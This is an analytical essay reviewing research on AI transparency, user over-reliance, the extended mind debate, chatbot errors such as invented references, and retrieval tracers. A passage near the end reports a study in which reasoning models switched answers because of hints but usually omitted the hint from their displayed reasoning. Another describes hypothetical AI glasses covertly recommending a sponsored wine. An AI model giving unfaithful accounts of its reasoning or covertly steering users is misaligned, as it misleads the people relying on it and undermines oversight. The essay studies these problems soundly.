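Other researchers have tried making people stop and think. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer 30 school science questions with a simulated AI assistant that was right about 71 per cent of the time. Participants answered alone, saw the assistant's suggestion, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the assistant out of ten. In one group, whenever a person's trust was above eight, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the suggestion before giving a final answer. This reduced over-reliance and improved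 their decisions. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before the suggestion did not help, which suggests that a delay works only if people have something to think about.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the timing of explanations. They gave people reasons why the AI might be wrong, either with every suggestion or only when trust was high, and the selective version worked better. In a later test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, the program gave such reasons, when it had them, to users with high trust. High-trust users who had at first disagreed with a wrong suggestion then adopted it 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.4 per cent in the group without this help. This supports the idea that the timing of reflective transparency matters. The method would be difficult to use outside a laboratory, though, because the program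 relied on ratings people gave after every question to determine when to intervene. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately.

Pauses and similar interruptions, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three such interruptions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people often found the most effective interruptions frustrating or cumbersome. This is the trade-off in the 2022 paper's table between better judgement and more fluent use.

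There is also some evidence that easy access to AI can discourage reflection. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council and deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. Participants read seven documents and wrote an essay defending their decision. Given ten minutes, people who had a chatbot throughout averaged 3.49 points for their arguments and use of sources, compared with 2.75 for people without one. Given 30 minutes, people without the chatbot scored higher, averaging 5.76 points compared with 4.71. Neither gap was statistically significant on its own, but the effect of having the chatbot at different stages depended significantly on the time available. Given 30 minutes, people who had it throughout also remembered significantly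 less of the documents than people who worked without it.

The experiment varied access to a chatbot and measured how well people thought about the council's decision. Because it did not vary the chatbot's transparency or measure how well people thought about the chatbot itself, it bears only indirectly on strong agency as Andrada, Clowes and Smart apply it to technology. It does suggest that a tool that helps someone in a hurry may be less useful to someone with time to think, or may even hinder them.

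## How the paper was used and challenged, 2022 to 2026

Crossref, which registers academic publications and tracks citations between them, listed 84 works citing *Varieties of Transparency* in a record stored in May 2026. That total is a poor guide to influence, because authors can cite a paper in passing. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) cite the Andrada, Clowes and Smart paper in their introduction for the point that "transparency" has too many meanings to express a policy aim. They list seven definitions, ranging from disclosing how a company collects data to giving enough detail for others to reproduce a result. They organise their survey around a system's data, workings and outputs rather than the difference between seeing into a system and seeing through it.

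Other authors have used that distinction, including Murray-Rust and colleagues in work on public services and several philosophers writing about chatbots and wearable devices. Direct criticism of the classification is hard to find. Most of the debate has been about whether a tool must go unnoticed to become part of its user's mind, a question the 2022 paper left open.

### Noticing a tool and thinking with it

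Smart, Andrada and Clowes answered that question themselves a few months later in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* (2022), where they argued that transparency-in-use is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to extend the mind. They said little about sufficiency, because nobody defends it, and spent most of the paper arguing against Wheeler and others who defend necessity.

Wheeler treats the condition as a test of whether a tool is part of the machinery of someone's thinking or only an influence on it. Smart and colleagues reply that people settle such questions about other machines without considering experience. A piston is part of what drives a car, whether or not anyone experiences it as transparent. Some researchers also think that spiders and slime moulds extend their cognition into their surroundings. Nobody knows what a spider experiences, if it experiences anything,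 so a test based on experience could not settle whether its cognition extends this way.

The original argument about Otto creates another difficulty for Wheeler. In it, Clark and Chalmers relied on what Otto's notebook does and dismissed how consulting it feels, so Smart and colleagues see no reason to insist on transparency-in-use.

Wheeler accepts that a mind shrinks when a tool breaks and its user notices it. Smart and colleagues agree that a pen that breaks during a long multiplication stops being part of the thinking, but they say this is only because it no longer helps with the calculation. The break both ends the pen's contribution and draws the user's attention.

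This is their most convincing argument, because it accounts for Wheeler's example without his condition. However, it covers only tools that stop working. If someone admires the nib of a new pen while continuing to multiply without difficulty, Wheeler's condition would put the pen outside the mind for those few seconds, which is hard to believe when the calculation has not changed. The piston analogy is less persuasive. Wheeler could reply that a mind, unlike a car, has a point of view, which may affect what belongs to it.

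Smart and colleagues also explain why transparency-in-use seemed so important. In their account, cognition extends when a person has an ability but the mechanism behind it reaches beyond the body. For example, we say that a woman can do long multiplication even if she needs pen and paper, as long as she handles them easily. If she fumbles with them, we start to wonder whether she can use them. Transparency-in-use often accompanies such abilities because both come with skill.

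Julian Hauser and Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, defend the condition by starting from a person's point of view, which is something the piston lacks. People perceive and act with some things and encounter others as objects, and Hauser and Naeem think only the first kind can be part of the thinker. They say critics have misunderstood the condition, which allows people to notice a tool as long as their use of it does not depend on noticing it.

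Hauser and Naeem's main example is a scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor. She is attending to her brain, but she is also thinking with it, just as she would if the screen showed a stranger's brain. Her experience might be exactly the same if she mistakenly believed the brain was a stranger's. This changes if she uses the display to suppress her alpha waves, a rhythm of brain activity, because she is then using what she observes about her brain to control it. But they say most of her thinking still runs through her brain in the ordinary way, and only this one process fails the condition.

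Hauser and Naeem defend the condition against counterexamples by dividing the use of a thing into separate processes. One counterexample comes from the computer game Tetris, where players rotate falling blocks partly to find out whether they will fit. The philosopher Marco Facchin argued that this is thinking done on the screen, even though the players are looking at the blocks. Hauser and Naeem answer that players need to attend to the blocks when slotting them into place but not when rotating them, and admit that only further research could support this. Their defence may protect the condition too well, because if a defender can always find an unnoticed process inside a noticed one, it is difficult to say what would count against the condition. They also don't answer the arguments about pistons and spiders.

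The brain scanner is more useful as a test of the conflict in *Varieties of Transparency* between inspecting a thing and using it. The scientist sees into her brain and through it at the same moment, so the two tasks need not conflict. They conflict only when they compete for attention. Her brain works without her supervision, so she can study the monitor freely, whereas a driver has to watch the road.

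### Errors, manipulation and smooth use

Wheeler wanted AI devices to attract notice so that their mistakes would not slip into users' beliefs. In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) think that users can often avoid absorbing such mistakes even when a device doesn't attract notice. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that tells blind people what is in front of them. Amna has an early version that often fails to mention closed doors, so she has to keep checking it and can't use it without noticing it. Later she learns to rely on what it reports without taking its silence to mean that nothing is there, and eventually she does this without effort.

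Saira's EarSpeak works well for months and then begins to miss tables. She knows there is a table in her kitchen, so the silence there alerts her. Naeem and Hauser call this sensitivity "epistemic integration". A user has it when her other beliefs would alert her to a fault in the device, even if she was not monitoring it. Saira can also inspect the device by using it to listen to the output of software that analyses it, much as the scientist uses her brain to study her brain.

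This defence works only against errors that clash with something the user already believes. In another of their examples, Faiza asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows that the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they get it directly from the sun, but she might well accept that they eat certain rocks. Naeem and Hauser recommend that devices report how confident they are and fail conspicuously when something goes wrong, and that experts be the ones to use expert systems. They also want systems that are prone to many subtle errors to stay noticeable during use. Wheeler gives the same advice but applies it more widely, and these are the systems that worried him most, so the two sides disagree less about design and use than about theory.

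They have no data on how often real users would catch a mistake. The experiment with LSAT questions gives some reason to doubt that users would do so often, since participants who saw explanations still left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025), Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues cite the 2022 paper when they describe AI tools as transparent-in-use, and add that users often don't know how the tools work or affect them. They ask whether such tools can change someone's standing as a moral agent, a person who can choose freely, deliberate about what is right and act on the result. They also cite later work by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink for the view that the main questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation are the same whether or not a device literally becomes part of the mind.

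In thought experiments by Telakivi and colleagues, Riku has trouble recognising other people's emotions and wears a helmet that detects them. He can now consider feelings he would have missed, so other people can fairly hold him responsible in more situations. Jari buys a device to improve his memory, but it sometimes gives him vivid memories of events that never happened, and he bases moral decisions on them. Telakivi and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, so the cases are not evidence about real products, but they show that becoming used to a device can go with either a gain or a loss of agency. Jari needs what Andrada and colleagues call transformational transparency, but he is badly placed to get it by reflection because he would be judging the device using memories it had altered. Somebody else would have to compare his memories with records.

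Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, raise a problem about fluency, though they do not cite the 2022 paper. When a passive tool works smoothly, its user can reasonably assume that it is responding only to what the user intends. Their counterexample is a smart racket that anticipates a player's strokes and alters them in ways she is not fully aware of, while she feels an uninterrupted flow of action. They think generative AI can do something similar to writing, by suggesting words that the writer accepts and regards as their own. They call this "midtended" cognition because it falls between what people intend by themselves and what they do with a passive tool.

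This complicates Andrada, Clowes and Smart's pairing of transparency-in-use with basic agency. The player acts fluently, but the racket partly determines what she does. Ease of use is therefore weak evidence that people are doing what they set out to do.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also imagine a diner hesitating over a wine list. The diner's AI glasses whisper the name of a wine whose maker has paid for the recommendation, and the diner may sincerely feel that this was the wine they wanted. Explaining the neural network would not help much, but a notice about the payment would, and the company could easily provide one.

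### Easy conversation and hidden workings

In 2024, the philosophers Heersmink, de Rooij and two colleagues at Tilburg University applied Andrada, Clowes and Smart's distinction in detail to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. They kept the term "reflective transparency" but narrowed it to seeing why a system does what it does. They divided this into access to the training data and an understanding of how the algorithm produces a particular answer. Their version leaves out energy use and effects on the user.

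Both chatbots lacked these kinds of transparency but were very easy to use. After a little practice, people stop noticing the text box and icons, and the answers are usually in plain language. The chatbots also answer follow-up questions and call themselves "I", which encourages people to treat them like a knowledgeable person.

Heersmink and colleagues argue that this combination makes it hard for people to trust a chatbot only as much as it deserves. They compare chatbot users with laypeople deciding whether to believe an expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a layperson who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still consider the expert's track record, biases and standing among other experts. Chatbot users have difficulty doing the same because they don't know which subjects the training data covered well, and even specialists can't usually explain why a prompt produced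 a particular answer. The chatbot's prose is also clear and confident, which people ordinarily take as a sign of competence.

The researchers illustrated the danger with tests from 2023. In March, one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and it gave a nineteenth-century date, which the paper reports as 1815 in one place and 1802 in another. Google's search engine answered 1503, and by July ChatGPT was answering 1502.

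In August they asked both chatbots for a short essay defending the extended mind thesis, with references. ChatGPT cited an article by "B. Hutchinson" and Bard cited a book by "J. Sutton" and "P. Levy". Neither the article nor the book exists. John Sutton and Neil Levy are real philosophers who have written about the extended mind. They have never published together, and a specialist would have been suspicious, but a student might have looked for the book.

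These few examples come from old systems and do not show how often the chatbots made such mistakes or how many people believed them. Unlike Heidegger's broken hammer, which any carpenter notices, a false date interrupts the conversation only for a reader who knows roughly when Leonardo lived.

Heersmink and colleagues therefore want developers to make chatbots less like people, link answers to sources and show how confident the system is. They accept that such reminders would interrupt the conversation, and that developers would have to balance them against ease of use. Google Maps can separate inspection from use, but this is harder with a chatbot because each answer may need checking when it appears.

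### Sources and reasoning on the screen

Many chatbots now link to sources, and some display reasoning before the answer. Whether this makes them reflectively transparent depends partly on where the displayed information comes from. In one of the 2023 tests, Bard summarised a book by Andy Clark and, when asked for its source, replied that it had also drawn on online articles and essays. When asked which ones, it replied that it could not help. Heersmink and colleagues accepted the first reply as evidence of what the summary was based on. But Bard generated that reply in the same way as everything else, including the reference to a book that does not exist. Unlike the scientist's scanner, which measures her brain regardless of what she believes about it, a chatbot describing itself only produces more output.

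A separate record of what the system retrieved is better evidence. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a chatbot they built, called Digital Andy, that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications into passages and stored the passages in a database. When a user asks a question, software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model, GPT-3.5, along with the question. A "tracer" lists the retrieved passages for the user.

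The tracer proved useful when they asked Digital Andy about Clark's cat, Lolo. Digital Andy answered correctly when the publications were divided into paragraphs, but did not recognise that Clark had a cat when they were divided into longer sections. The tracer showed that the first version had retrieved a paragraph about Lolo and the second had retrieved nothing about her. The fault was therefore in the search, not in how the model wrote its answer, and a developer could correct it by using shorter passages.

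The same project shows that a model can draw on knowledge that its list of sources leaves out. Smart and colleagues turned off retrieval and asked the model who Otto was. With its standard instructions, it remarked on the Germanic origins of the name. When they told it to impersonate Clark, it correctly identified Otto as the man with the notebook, probably because it had learned about him in training. The tracer records only what the model received. When Digital Andy lists a passage about Otto, the passage may have shaped the answer, or the model may have been able to answer without it.

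The same doubt applies more strongly to displayed reasoning. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced an answer. Mei and colleagues noted in 2023 that a system which writes its own rationales may give one that does not match the decision it is supposed to explain. An explanation can also fit the answer but omit the factor that decided it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, so a reader of the displayed reasoning would usually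 not have known that the hint had made a difference. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. The test also used hints that a model could follow without writing anything down. In a long calculation, a model may rely more on its written steps, which would then give a better account of how it reached its answer.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking the date of the Mona Lisa can follow a link to a museum's website and doesn't need to know what produced the chatbot's answer. An applicant who suspects that a chatbot marked her down for being a woman needs to know whether her sex affected the result, and sensible-looking reasoning about her qualifications would not show that. An investigator could learn more by submitting the same application many times under a man's name and comparing the results.
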